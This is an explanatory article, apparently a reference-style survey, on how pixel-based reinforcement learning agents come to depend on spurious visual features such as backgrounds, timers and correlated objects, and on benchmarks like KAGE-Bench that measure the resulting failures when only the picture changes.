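# Spurious background features in pixel-based reinforcement learning, and concept bottlenecks as a correction

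## What is a pixel-based policy, and when is a feature of its picture spurious?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, collects a numerical reward when things go well, and gradually shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings in more reward. Video games became a popular testing ground for this in the 2010s because the score serves as the reward and a neural network can play from the screen image alone, without being told the rules. Networks that learn this way often play very well, but they can come to depend on a part of the picture that doesn't matter to the task, such as the scenery or an on-screen timer, because it happens to go along with the right move. If someone then changes that part, the network can play much worse, even though a person would find the game no harder than before. One proposed correction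 is the concept bottleneck, which makes the agent choose its moves based on a list of named quantities, such as the height of the ball, that a person can read and edit.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in a state $s$ and the agent picks an action $a$. The agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. In the table-tennis game Pong, the state is roughly the position and velocity of the ball and the two paddles, the useful actions are up, down and stay, and the reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost.

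A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$. The discount factor $\gamma$ (0.99 is common) makes a later reward count slightly less than the same reward now. The best action in a state leads to the highest expected total if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.

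A pixel-based policy has to manage without $s$. Its input is a few recent frames of the game, and its output is an action.

### The Atari set-up

Most of the experiments use the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package from 2013 that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard input as the last four frames in greyscale, each shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. The input includes four frames because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving.

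The network is small by current standards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes the layout that became the default. Three convolutional layers slide small pattern detectors across the image, with 32 detectors in the first layer and 64 in each of the next two. These are followed by a layer of 512 units and one output for each available action. Atari games have between 3 and 18 actions.

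Two training algorithms come up repeatedly. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the total future reward after each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network to output action probabilities directly. It raises the probabilities of actions that turned out better than expected and limits how much each update can change them.

Neither algorithm labels the ball's pixels for the network. According to *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DeepMind's plain-language account of DQN, the network received only the raw pixels, the set of available actions and the game score. It learned which features of the picture to use by training to raise the score.

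Atari games are also deterministic by default, so an agent could ignore the picture and memorise a sequence of button presses. The usual defence is "sticky actions", which make the environment repeat the agent's previous action, instead of taking the new one, with probability 0.25. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), sticky actions cut the Asterix score of the Brute, an algorithm that exploits determinism, from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's score fell from 3,501 to 3,123. So DQN was reacting to the screen, but sticky actions do not test which part of it.

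### The game behind the picture

An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which hold the ball's position, the score and whatever else the game has to remember. The console draws each frame from those bytes. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) describe a causal chain that runs from a hidden game state, through a rendering function that turns it into pixels, to the network and then the action.

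The chain matters because an experimenter can reach into it at two different places. One is the rendering. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, built a platform game around this idea. Write $O_\xi(o \mid s)$ for the probability of seeing picture $o$ in state $s$ under visual settings $\xi$ (background colour, lighting and so on). A pixel policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ then behaves, in terms of the hidden state, like

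$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(o \mid s).$$

A visual shift is a change in $\xi$. It changes what the agent does in a given state but not the rules, the movement or the rewards, so what the agent should do stays the same. Any difference in score between two visual settings therefore comes entirely from changes in how the agent plays.

The other place to make a change is the hidden state. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a custom copy of the Atari game Amidar in which researchers can add or remove one character, or change one of its properties, without changing anything else. In the original games, researchers can get a similar effect by overwriting individual bytes of memory while the game runs.

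### When a feature is spurious

Split whatever determines the picture into the feature in question, $f$, and everything else, $c$, and write $A^*(f,c)$ for the set of best actions. The feature is spurious when

- during training, $f$ goes with the right action, so that knowing $f$ helps to predict it, and
- replacing $f$ by another value $f'$ while holding $c$ fixed leaves the best actions as they were: $A^*(f',c) = A^*(f,c)$.

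Suppose a platform game always sends its first enemy at the tenth second and shows a timer in the corner. In training, the enemy and a timer reading of 10 predict equally well when the agent should jump. If an experimenter repaints the timer to read 37 and leaves the enemy in place, the agent should still jump. If the experimenter removes the enemy and leaves the timer at 10, it has no reason to jump. The timer is therefore the spurious feature. An agent that jumps because the timer reads 10 has learned a shortcut, which is a decision rule that works in training because of a spurious feature and fails when that feature changes.

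Both conditions concern the game. A picture can be full of spurious features that a particular network never touches.

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) gives a related definition, in which a feature of an image is non-spurious if adding it to an image that lacks it would change the correct label. For the label "dog", a dog's face is non-spurious and grass is spurious. In *Seeing is not Believing* (2023), Ding, Shi and colleagues attribute the correlation to an unobserved common cause that makes parts of the state change together. In the invented platform game, that cause would be the internal clock, which drives both the timer and the enemy.

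Researchers use "spurious" more loosely than this. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of 287 papers, found four working meanings: the correlation does not generalise to new data (44% of papers), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is one a human would not use (18%). Some papers fell under more than one. The definition by intervention is a version of the relevance meaning, and it can give a different answer from the generalisation meaning. For example, if a feature tracks the right action in every copy of a game that anyone will ever play, a rule based on it generalises but is still a shortcut. Whether the shortcut is a defect depends on whether anyone expects the game to change.

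"Holding everything else fixed" is also harder than it sounds. Atrey and colleagues borrow the term "fat-hand" intervention for a manipulation that is meant to alter one thing but also alters other relevant things. A visual shift automatically meets the second condition, that the best action stays the same, because it doesn't change the underlying game. A change to the hidden state might alter the best action, so researchers have to argue that it doesn't.

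### Scenery, displays, layouts and correlated objects

The features that have come under suspicion fall into four groups.

Scenery is the backdrop, the walls and the colours. It is the easiest to test because repainting it is a pure visual shift. Some things that stand still are not scenery in this sense. For example, the maze in Ms. Pac-Man never moves, but it determines where the player can go.

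On-screen displays include the score, the remaining lives and the timer. An agent should in principle be able to ignore them, but networks do not always do so, and the OCAtari software has an option to filter them out. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a network with two branches that plays the racing game Enduro. The branch that estimates how well the game is going was sensitive to the pixels of the score. The branch that compares actions was more sensitive to cars about to collide with the player, so the score may not have affected the steering much. Some displays do matter for play, such as the oxygen gauge in the submarine game Seaquest, which a player must watch to avoid drowning.

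Level layout covers regularities in where things are. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin was at the end of every training level, so going to the end and going to the coin were the same behavior until the coin was moved.

Correlated objects are not the focus of the task but move along with it. The main case is the opponent's paddle in Pong, which follows the ball, so an agent can place its own paddle by watching the opponent's. The opponent's paddle is not strictly background, since it moves, is part of the hidden state, and is what the player must get the ball past. Researchers nevertheless treat it as the same problem. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call the link between the opponent's paddle and the right move a "spurious correlation"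 and cite CoinRun as an earlier instance.

Whether the opponent's paddle is spurious depends on the decision. It is spurious for catching the ball, because for a given ball path, the place to meet the ball is the same wherever the opponent stands. It may not be spurious for aiming the return, because a good shot goes where the opponent isn't. For language tasks, *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly separates features that have no bearing on the correct label from features that people call spurious even though the label partly depends on them, and argues that the second kind is more common. A model that completely ignored a feature of the second kind would sometimes be wrong. In Pong, ignoring the opponent seems to hurt play only a little, since Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues trained agents that never observed it and still played well.

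### Reliance and disruption

Suppose a feature changes and the score drops. There are two quite different explanations, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

A policy relies on a feature when it uses that feature for information. In CoinRun, when experimenters moved the coin, trained agents still went to the end of the level and left the coin behind.

Disruption means that the unfamiliar picture degraded the network's output, whether or not the network had ever used the feature to choose actions. In KAGE-Bench, agents trained against a black background had a 92.2% lower success rate when tested against a purple one.

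The KAGE-Bench case is unusually clear because the background was black in every training frame, whatever the right action was. Its colour carried no information for a policy to rely on, so it fails the first condition of the definition above and was not a spurious feature. A change in background colour that doesn't affect the task can therefore make a policy fail even when the policy has learned no shortcut involving that colour.

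Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, acknowledge part of this difficulty. They write that a lower score on a modified game does not by itself imply a wrong strategy, since it could come from poor adaptation. They therefore test agents on simplifications, which are variations on which human players keep up their scores. This addresses the objection that the new game is harder, but does much less to address the objection that the change disrupts the network, because people cope easily with strange colours and missing objects, and a network may not.

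How an agent fails is better evidence. An agent that relies on a feature should go wrong in the direction the feature points, as the CoinRun agents did. The test is also stronger if the altered picture contains only familiar things in a new arrangement. Deleting an object from the screen is a poor test because it removes information and makes the picture unfamiliar at the same time. Such tests are still needed when researchers look inside the network. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) measure how strongly each object on the screen affects a network's output. They state that these measurements alone cannot establish that the policy uses an object, and they pair them with tests of behaviour.

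### The human-normalised score

Raw scores mean different things in different games, so researchers usually rescale them:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Random play comes out at 0 and a human reference player at 100. (Some papers leave out the factor of 100.) In Pong the raw score is points won minus points lost in a game to 21. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues use −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human, and their pixel-based PPO agent averaged 16.4:

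$$100 \times \frac{16.4-(-20.7)}{14.6-(-20.7)} = 100 \times \frac{37.1}{35.3} \approx 105$$

So the agent was slightly better than the human reference. A perfect 21 would give only 118, so an agent can score far below human level on Pong but only slightly above it.

The figure depends on the human reference score and the version of the game, which are easy to overlook. The 2015 double Q-learning paper gives a human reference of 9.3 for Pong, which would put the same agent at 124%. The same group's PPO agent averaged 20.9 on an older version of the Pong environment, or 118%. Even random play may score differently on a modified game, so Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues measured it separately on each variation. They also used expert players as their human reference, so their percentages are not comparable with the ones above.

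People can score far above 100 on this scale, where the human world records for 58 Atari games have a median of about 4,400. Kumaran and Hassabis describe the reference player as a professional games tester, but *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) calls the same baseline a beginner's.

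## Why can training for reward teach a network to use the wrong feature?

An agent is rewarded for its actions, regardless of which part of the picture it used to choose them. If the scenery and the enemies both indicate the right move throughout training, a network can score equally well by using either. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) named the resulting problem and gave it a simple mathematical form.

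### The timer in Sonic

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* uses *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a platform game in which the character mostly runs to the right, as its motivating case. Agents were rewarded for horizontal progress during training on 47 levels, then tested on 11 others. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and score in the corner, as well as clouds and background textures. All of these change with progress. The clouds slide backwards as the character moves forwards, and because the game is deterministic, an agent that always runs a level the same way meets each obstacle at the same timer reading.

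An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached a training reward of 5,000, the level at which Song and colleagues stopped training the agents that saw the full image. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, the mean reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

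The scoreboard was enough to get through the training levels, and hiding it helped a bit on new ones. But agents without it still earned only about a quarter of the training reward on the new levels, so the scoreboard probably accounts for a small part of the shortfall. The training and test rewards aren't strictly comparable, because test episodes began at various points in the levels.

### Why the score cannot separate two features that agree

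Suppose two features have the same value in every training frame. A policy that uses one then chooses the same actions, visits the same states and collects the same reward as a policy that uses the other. Which feature the network learns to use therefore depends on its design, its random starting weights and the training algorithm, not on the reward. The reward can differ between the two policies only if the features differ in some frames, and if those frames are rare, they have little effect on the average reward.

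In practice, features rarely agree perfectly, and when they differ, reward can favour the wrong one. In an invented driving game, the agent should steer to the centre of the road, $y$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The agent gets two readings of $y$. The road is faint, so its reading, $x_1 = y + e_1$, has noise $e_1$ with variance 0.04. A line of hills happens to follow the road in every training level and is easier to see, so its reading, $x_2 = y + e_2$, has noise $e_2$ with variance 0.01. The two readings have a correlation of 0.98.

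If the reward is minus the squared steering error, the best linear rule $a = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ weights each reading by the inverse of its noise variance:

$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{1 + 1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad w_1 = \frac{25}{126} \approx 0.20, \qquad w_2 = \frac{100}{126} \approx 0.79.$$

The rule that uses both features gives the hills four times the weight of the road. Its mean squared error in training is 0.008, against 0.038 for the best rule that uses the road alone, so training for reward moves the agent away from the road-only rule, which is the one we want. On a level where the hills are unrelated to the road, the error of the rule that uses both rises to 1.28, which is worse than the 1.00 the agent would get by never steering, while the error of the road-only rule stays at 0.038.

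If we swap the noise levels so that the road is clearer than the hills, the hills still get a weight of 0.20, because two noisy readings together are more accurate than one. Pong may contain a real example of such a pair, since its ball flickers on the screen and the opponent's paddle follows the ball.

### One hidden game, many renderings

Song and colleagues hold the hidden game fixed and change only how each level, $\theta$, turns the state into an observation:

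$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

Here $f(s)$ is the useful part, such as the player's character and the monsters, which looks the same in every level. The decorative part, $g_\theta(s)$, also depends on the state, so it carries information about what to do, but in a form that changes from level to level. The function $h$ combines the two into one image. The generalisation gap is the average reward on the training levels minus the average over all possible levels. The levels differ only in appearance, so any gap beyond chance differences in sampling comes from the policy's response to $g_\theta$.

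One study first examined this problem in a linear control task, where the policy multiplies the observation by a matrix and the cost grows with the squares of the state and the action. The observation had 100 useful values and 1,000 decorative ones. With a single training level, a policy can achieve exactly the same cost using the useful values, the decorative ones or any mixture of the two. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative values.

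A one-step version has an exact solution. Let $a$ be the share of the correct action that comes from the useful part and $b$ the share from the decoration, so that $a + b = 1$ in each of $m$ training levels. One set of weights on the useful part serves every level, but each level's decoration needs a set of its own (the proof assumes that the decorations don't overlap). The total squared size of the weights is therefore proportional to $a^2 + mb^2$. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the smallest solution:

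$$a = \frac{m}{m+1}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{m+1}.$$

After one level, half of the action comes from decoration. After ten levels it's down to 9%, and it never quite reaches zero.

Random starting weights are another source of error, because gradient descent doesn't change them for any combination of inputs that never occurs in training. In an example with 10 useful numbers, 1,000 decorative ones and ten levels, the paper's formula gives an expected cost on a new level of 0.05 from the leftover share $b$ and 50 from the starting weights, compared with 5 for doing nothing. But the example uses large starting weights, and making them ten times smaller would reduce the 50 to 0.5.

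### Does a bigger network help?

Song and colleagues often found that larger networks memorised less decoration. Adding linear layers to the control policy shrank the gap between training and test scores, even though these layers did not expand what the policy could compute. In simulated control tasks with ten training levels, extra width or depth improved test scores in several cases, depending on the task and the type of unit.

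They then built 84 × 84 images, with half of each image useful and half decorative, and compared three convolutional networks with about 600,000, 622,000 and 823,000 parameters. On new levels, the networks ranked in the same order as they were known to on CoinRun, with the largest best. In a separate test, they showed the networks only the decorative half, so the only way to succeed was to memorise each level. The smallest network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, the middle one could memorise 2 but not 5, and the largest could not memorise even 2.

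Using a larger network doesn't reliably solve the problem, however. Well-known image-recognition networks trained on 100 CoinRun levels all scored 9 or 10 in training but between 2.5 and 6.5 on new levels. Versions of one design with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 there. CoinRun levels differ in layout as well as decoration, so decoration may not account for the whole drop.

### Features that are easy to read

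In the driving example, the network used the hills because they were the better predictor in training. A network can also use a worse predictor if it is easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls a feature's usefulness as a predictor its "predictivity" and its ease of extraction its "availability". The paper tests their effects on generated data with two classes and two features. The "core" feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. The "shortcut" feature did so no more often, and usually less, but it was amplified before both were mixed into an input of 100 numbers. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so the paper counts only the reliance beyond that.

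When both features predicted equally well, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it predicted less well. Linear networks showed little of this bias. Networks with the usual non-linear units showed more, and the bias grew with depth.

Hermann and colleagues derived that, in a simplified two-layer network with rectified linear units, the feature with the larger product $a\mu$ has more influence, where $a$ is the feature's amplification and $\mu$ measures how far apart it puts the two classes. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.04$. By this formula, amplifying the less accurate feature just over 1.24 times as much as the other is enough to make it dominant.

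In images, a feature can be amplified by covering more area. A network that classified pictures by the colours of a circle and a square relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on pictures where the background suggested the wrong class. These experiments used classifiers, not game-playing agents, but games have the same imbalance. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most of the pixels in a platform game have nothing to do with the objective.

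Song and Hermann tested different kinds of feature, which may explain why the finding on depth seems to contradict Song's results. Song's decoration changed its meaning with each level, so using it meant learning many separate rules, while Hermann's shortcut meant the same thing in every example. A deeper network could well be worse at memorising many rules and quicker to adopt a single easy one.

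### Agreement that the agent produces itself

Features can also become correlated because of how the agent behaves. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In one of its mazes, a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals gives the reward. A trained agent takes one path after green and another after purple, so its location then reveals the colour and it can forget the signal. When a patch of ice was added that pushed agents from one path to the other, PPO agents could no longer choose the right goal, even though the maze was drawn the same way and the signal had the same meaning.

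DQN trains on stored experience, which includes the less direct paths its earlier policies took. It handled the ice when it stored 100,000 steps but not when it stored 10,000. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones let PPO handle the ice in this maze, but such noise wasn't enough in another maze. Suau and colleagues see the timer as an example of the same problem, since its reading tracks the agent's position only while the agent follows its usual route.

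*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) found that training on advantages partly protects against using the wrong feature. An action's advantage is its expected total reward minus the average for the situation. Training on advantages shrinks the updates from state–action pairs the agent meets constantly, which gives rare pairs more influence. Agents trained this way coped better when forced off their usual path than agents trained on expected total reward. But PPO ordinarily uses advantages and still failed in the earlier mazes, and Suau reports that details such as batch size can change the outcome considerably.

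PPO has a further weakness when one network both chooses actions and estimates future reward. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes two levels of the platform game Ninja with equivalent opening scenes. One has a black background and takes 24 steps to finish, and the other has a blue background and takes 50. The right first move is the same in both, but the discounted reward is higher in the shorter level. To predict that reward, the network has to tell the levels apart, which it can easily do by background colour. The colour is unrelated to the right action here, so it isn't a spurious feature in the sense defined earlier. But the network learns it to estimate reward, and it can then affect actions on new levels.

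### Too many features or too few

A network may fail on a changed game because it never extracted the information it needed, or because it extracted that information and then misused it. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by splitting the agent into a recognition part $\rho_0$, which turns the picture into features, and a decision part $\pi_0$, which turns features into actions. If $V$ is the expected discounted reward and $V^*$ the best achievable, then

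$$R^{\text{rec}} = V^* - \max_\pi V(\rho_0, \pi), \qquad R^{\text{dec}} = \max_\pi V(\rho_0,\pi) - V(\rho_0,\pi_0).$$

To estimate decision regret and recognition regret on a changed game, researchers freeze the agent's recognition part and retrain only its decision part on that game. The resulting improvement is the decision regret, and the remaining gap between this agent and one trained entirely on the changed game is the recognition regret.

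High recognition regret indicates an under-specific representation, which has dropped information the task requires. High decision regret indicates an over-specific one, which keeps irrelevant details along with the required information, so the decision part treats equivalent situations as different.

Hüyük and colleagues' Pong experiment produced both. They made the game deterministic, ended it after the first point, and added a progress bar that counted frames and decorative images computed from the game state. Different agents observed different parts of this picture, and all of them played almost perfectly in training. The table gives the agents' total regret on changed games, where 0 means no loss and 1 is roughly the maximum.

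| What the agent observed | New starting positions | New decorations |
|---|---|---|
| Game, counter and decorations | 0.655 | 0.699 |
| Game and decorations | 0.001 | 0.642 |
| Game only | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Counter only | 0.954 | 0.023 |

The agent that saw only the counter had learned a timed sequence of moves. It didn't need to see the ball because the ball always took the same path, but the agent failed as soon as the starting position changed. Most of its regret (0.737) was recognition regret, as one would expect for an agent that couldn't see the ball.

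The agent that observed everything is more informative because it always had the ball in view. Adding the counter still raised its regret on new starting positions from 0.001 to 0.655. Almost all of that was decision regret, so its features still contained what it needed to play. The test kept the same kinds of objects on the screen and changed only how the counter lined up with the game, so reliance on the counter explains the result better than disruption by an unfamiliar picture. Reward training can therefore produce such a shortcut, but this experiment doesn't show that it usually does, since ordinary Pong has no frame counter and lasts far longer than one point.

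Reducing one kind of regret can increase the other. In a small maze, the colour of the key and door corresponded to the door's location during training but was always grey in testing. The unmodified agent failed mainly through decision regret. When the researchers cut the number of features the network could pass on, decision regret fell, but total regret did not improve because the network relied on the colour instead, which raised recognition regret.

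### Which failures this explains

The account predicts that errors will follow the misleading feature, and recent work finds such errors outside games too. In *Spurious Tool Use (2026)*, language-model agents trained by reward used web search for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. The factual questions always came with a particular formatting cue, and when the researchers attached that cue to a mathematics question, an agent called the search tool. *When Listening Becomes Easier (2026)* measures this kind of error in robots by pairing the instruction for one task with the visual cue for another and counting how often the robot attempts the cue's task.

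Song's model is less useful when a spurious feature works the same way in every training level, as in CoinRun and Pong. In the model's notation, such a feature belongs with $f$, the part that doesn't vary, so adding more levels of the same kind won't reduce the network's reliance on it. Training has to include cases where the spurious feature and the relevant one don't occur together. Ding and colleagues give the example of a car trained in heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. More training under those conditions won't teach it to separate brightness from traffic, but training on busy nights might.

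Agreement between features also cannot explain the failures in KAGE-Bench, where the background was black throughout training. The result on starting weights suggests one possible cause. If black pixels enter a linear policy as zeros, training never adjusts the weights attached to them, so the values of a new colour are multiplied by the random weights set at the start. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights across the whole picture, so this could be only part of the explanation for them.

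## How much does performance fall when only the picture changes?

A trained agent can fail almost completely after a visual change that wouldn't stop a person from playing. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, showed this with Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained an agent to a score of 302, then added a stationary rectangle, an occasionally moving square, green lines or diagonals to the background. With no further training, the agent scored 3, 0, 2 and 0, respectively. When a second network redrew each altered frame to look like the original game, the same agent scored between 300 and 362.

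In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) put driving videos behind 16 Atari games. Their agents also saw the videos during training, so the experiment measured how much a busy background hinders learning, not what happens when the background changes. In the four games where they also tried random noise, agents did best with a plain black background and worst with video.

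In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) trained agents to control simulated robots in plain scenes, then gradually blended a video into the background. The best agents lost half their score before the video made up a tenth of the blend.

### One visual change at a time

KAGE-Bench, the platform game introduced earlier, covers many more kinds of change and tests each separately. The character has 500 steps to travel right over uneven ground. It succeeds if it covers a distance of 490, and a near-perfect run covers about 500. The agent sees one 128 × 128 pixel colour frame at a time and can move left, move right and jump. It earns reward for covering new ground and is penalised for each jump, step and moment without progress.

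Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents with a convolutional network much like the Atari default. They used 34 pairs of visual settings, each with a training setting and a test setting that differed in one way. For each pair, they trained ten agents from different random starts for 25 million steps each. They chose the pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of agent, to include both mild and severe failures, so an average across pairs partly reflects that choice.

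The design rests on a small theorem. The formula given earlier for $\pi_\xi(a \mid s)$ averages the agent's behaviour over the pictures that a hidden state can produce, and Cherepanov and colleagues call the result the induced state policy. Write $J_\xi(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of the pixel policy $\pi$ under visual settings $\xi$, and $J(\pi_\xi)$ for that of the induced policy acting directly on the hidden state. The two are equal, so for any two visual settings

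$$J_\xi(\pi) - J_{\xi'}(\pi) = J(\pi_\xi) - J(\pi_{\xi'}).$$

The proof follows the order of events in one step of the game. The state produces a picture, the picture produces an action, and the next state depends only on the old state and the action. Because the picture affects later states only through the action, we can average it out.

For example, suppose the character has reached a ledge and the agent jumps with probability 0.9 when the picture is clean. A filter then adds new random grain to every frame. If 30% of grainy pictures leave that probability at 0.9 and the rest cut it to 0.1, the induced policy jumps with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. An agent that read the hidden state perfectly but jumped at ledges only 34% of the time would do exactly as badly there. The same reasoning applies to reward, distance and success. It assumes that the agent has no memory, which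 holds here because the agent sees one frame at a time.

The theorem says nothing about why the agent's response to the picture changed.

### Changing the background

Across the ten background pairs, average success fell from 0.90 to 0.42, a relative drop of 53.3%. The table lists the seven pairs in which the character was a simple shape.

| Background in training | Background in testing | Success in training setting | Success in test setting | Loss |
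|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Random noise | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| Black | 128 images | 0.90 | 0.06 | 93.3% |
| Black | Purple | 0.90 | 0.07 | 92.2% |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 | 18.8% |
| One image | A different image | 0.94 | 0.85 | 9.6% |
| Three images | A different image | 0.77 | 0.78 | −1.3% |

Agents that trained on a black background nearly always failed in testing, and the others mostly succeeded, so the average of 0.42 doesn't describe any of these pairs. The three remaining pairs, which used an animated skeleton as the character, followed the same pattern. Performance fell 99.0% from black to purple and 8.3% from one image to another, but didn't fall from three images to a new one. Across all ten pairs, the five that began with black fell from 0.91 to 0.03, and the other five fell from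 0.89 to 0.83.

Some of the training scores include agents that never learned the game. A mean of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.10 is what you'd get if nine agents succeeded every time and one never did. The scores for three images (0.77 and 0.78) probably include a couple of such failures. The skeleton version, which scored 0.97 and 0.98, leads to the same conclusion without them.

The test scores are also optimistic, because Cherepanov and colleagues tested each agent repeatedly during training and kept its best result in each setting. They wanted to know whether a gap could be closed in principle, but in practice nobody could pick the best moment without access to the test setting. The large drops are more convincing as a result, since even at their best, agents trained on black backgrounds succeeded against noise only 1% of the time. The very small drops are weaker evidence, because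 an agent might have transferred well at one point in training and badly later.

In this game, a fixed policy that ignores the screen and presses right and jump at every step reaches the goal 59% of the time. Its total reward is about −5,000, because each jump loses 10 points, while the trained agents scored between about −10 and −40 in the settings where nearly all of them learned the game. So the trained agents had learned to jump when the ground required it, and they needed the picture to do that. But when the background changed, they reached the goal less often, on average, than the fixed policy.

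Zhang and colleagues replaced the whole picture with noise in a set of simulated robot tasks, and agents trained on the noise did as well as agents trained on the original images. Those tasks can't show which parts of the picture an agent uses, because an agent can do well on them without using any of it.

### Lighting, colour and lookalikes

| What changed | Pairs | Success in training setting | Success in test setting | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
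|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Light sources | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distracting characters and shapes | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Appearance of the player's character | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% |

Filters reduced success the most, while backgrounds reduced distance the most. The two measures differ because success requires almost the whole course, so a few mistimed jumps are enough to miss it. Removing all colour from the picture cut success from 1.00 to 0.02, but the average distance only fell from 499 to 436, so those agents could still more or less play. With noise in the background, the average distance fell from 456 to 124.

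Distractors reduced performance mainly when they looked like the player. Scattering other characters through the level had almost no effect, but adding seven moving shapes identical to the agent's own cut success by 92.0%. That result needs a different interpretation from the others, because it's hard for anyone to tell which of eight identical shapes is the player from a single frame.

The table's order doesn't carry over to other benchmarks. In *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, Grigsby and Qi (2020) also changed one visual factor at a time, in simulated robot tasks, and found lighting to be among the mildest. An agent that scored 919 at making a two-legged figure walk still scored 830 under new lighting, but 106 with a new background and 31 with a new floor. Their lighting varied within limits chosen to keep the important parts of the scene visible, while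 some KAGE-Bench settings are drastic. How much an agent loses depends on the size of the change, and there is no obvious way to compare the size of a lighting change with that of a background change. Cherepanov and colleagues also warn against treating their order as universal.

### Did the agents rely on the background?

The background results from Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that abrupt failures happen because a new background disrupts the policy. The researchers present such failures as a danger for policies that rely on "incidental visual correlations", but every collapse came after training on plain black, which, as noted earlier, gives a policy nothing to rely on. Background images do carry some information, because by default they scroll as the character advances, yet agents trained on them lost little when the image changed. If reliance on the background caused the failures,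 we'd expect the opposite pattern.

This doesn't show that agents would ignore a background that predicted the right move. The game appears to generate its terrain at random, so the distance the character has travelled probably does little to predict when to jump, and an agent would gain little by learning from a scrolling image. The earlier Pong experiment with a frame counter is better evidence on that question, because the counter did predict the right move.

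The same objection applies to the Breakout failures. If the original background never varied, it too carried no information, so the agent can't have been relying on it. Gamrian and Goldberg's rectangle was also the same size as a brick, so the network may have responded to it as a brick.

Black is a much worse training background than an image, possibly because black pixels enter the network as zeros and leave some weights untrained, as the last section suggested. Another possibility is that any single flat colour would be as bad, because the network never has to learn to find the character and the ground against a varied backdrop. None of the ten pairs uses a single colour other than black for training, so they can't show which explanation is right. Training on plain purple and testing on black would help to decide.

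Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a similar platformer with fixed visuals. They then froze its encoder, the part of the network that turns the picture into a list of numbers for the rest to act on, and computed the principal components, the directions in which those numbers varied most during training. Next, they kept the game state fixed and changed the background, added lookalikes or redrew the character. Ten principal components accounted for nearly all of the resulting shift in the encoder's output.

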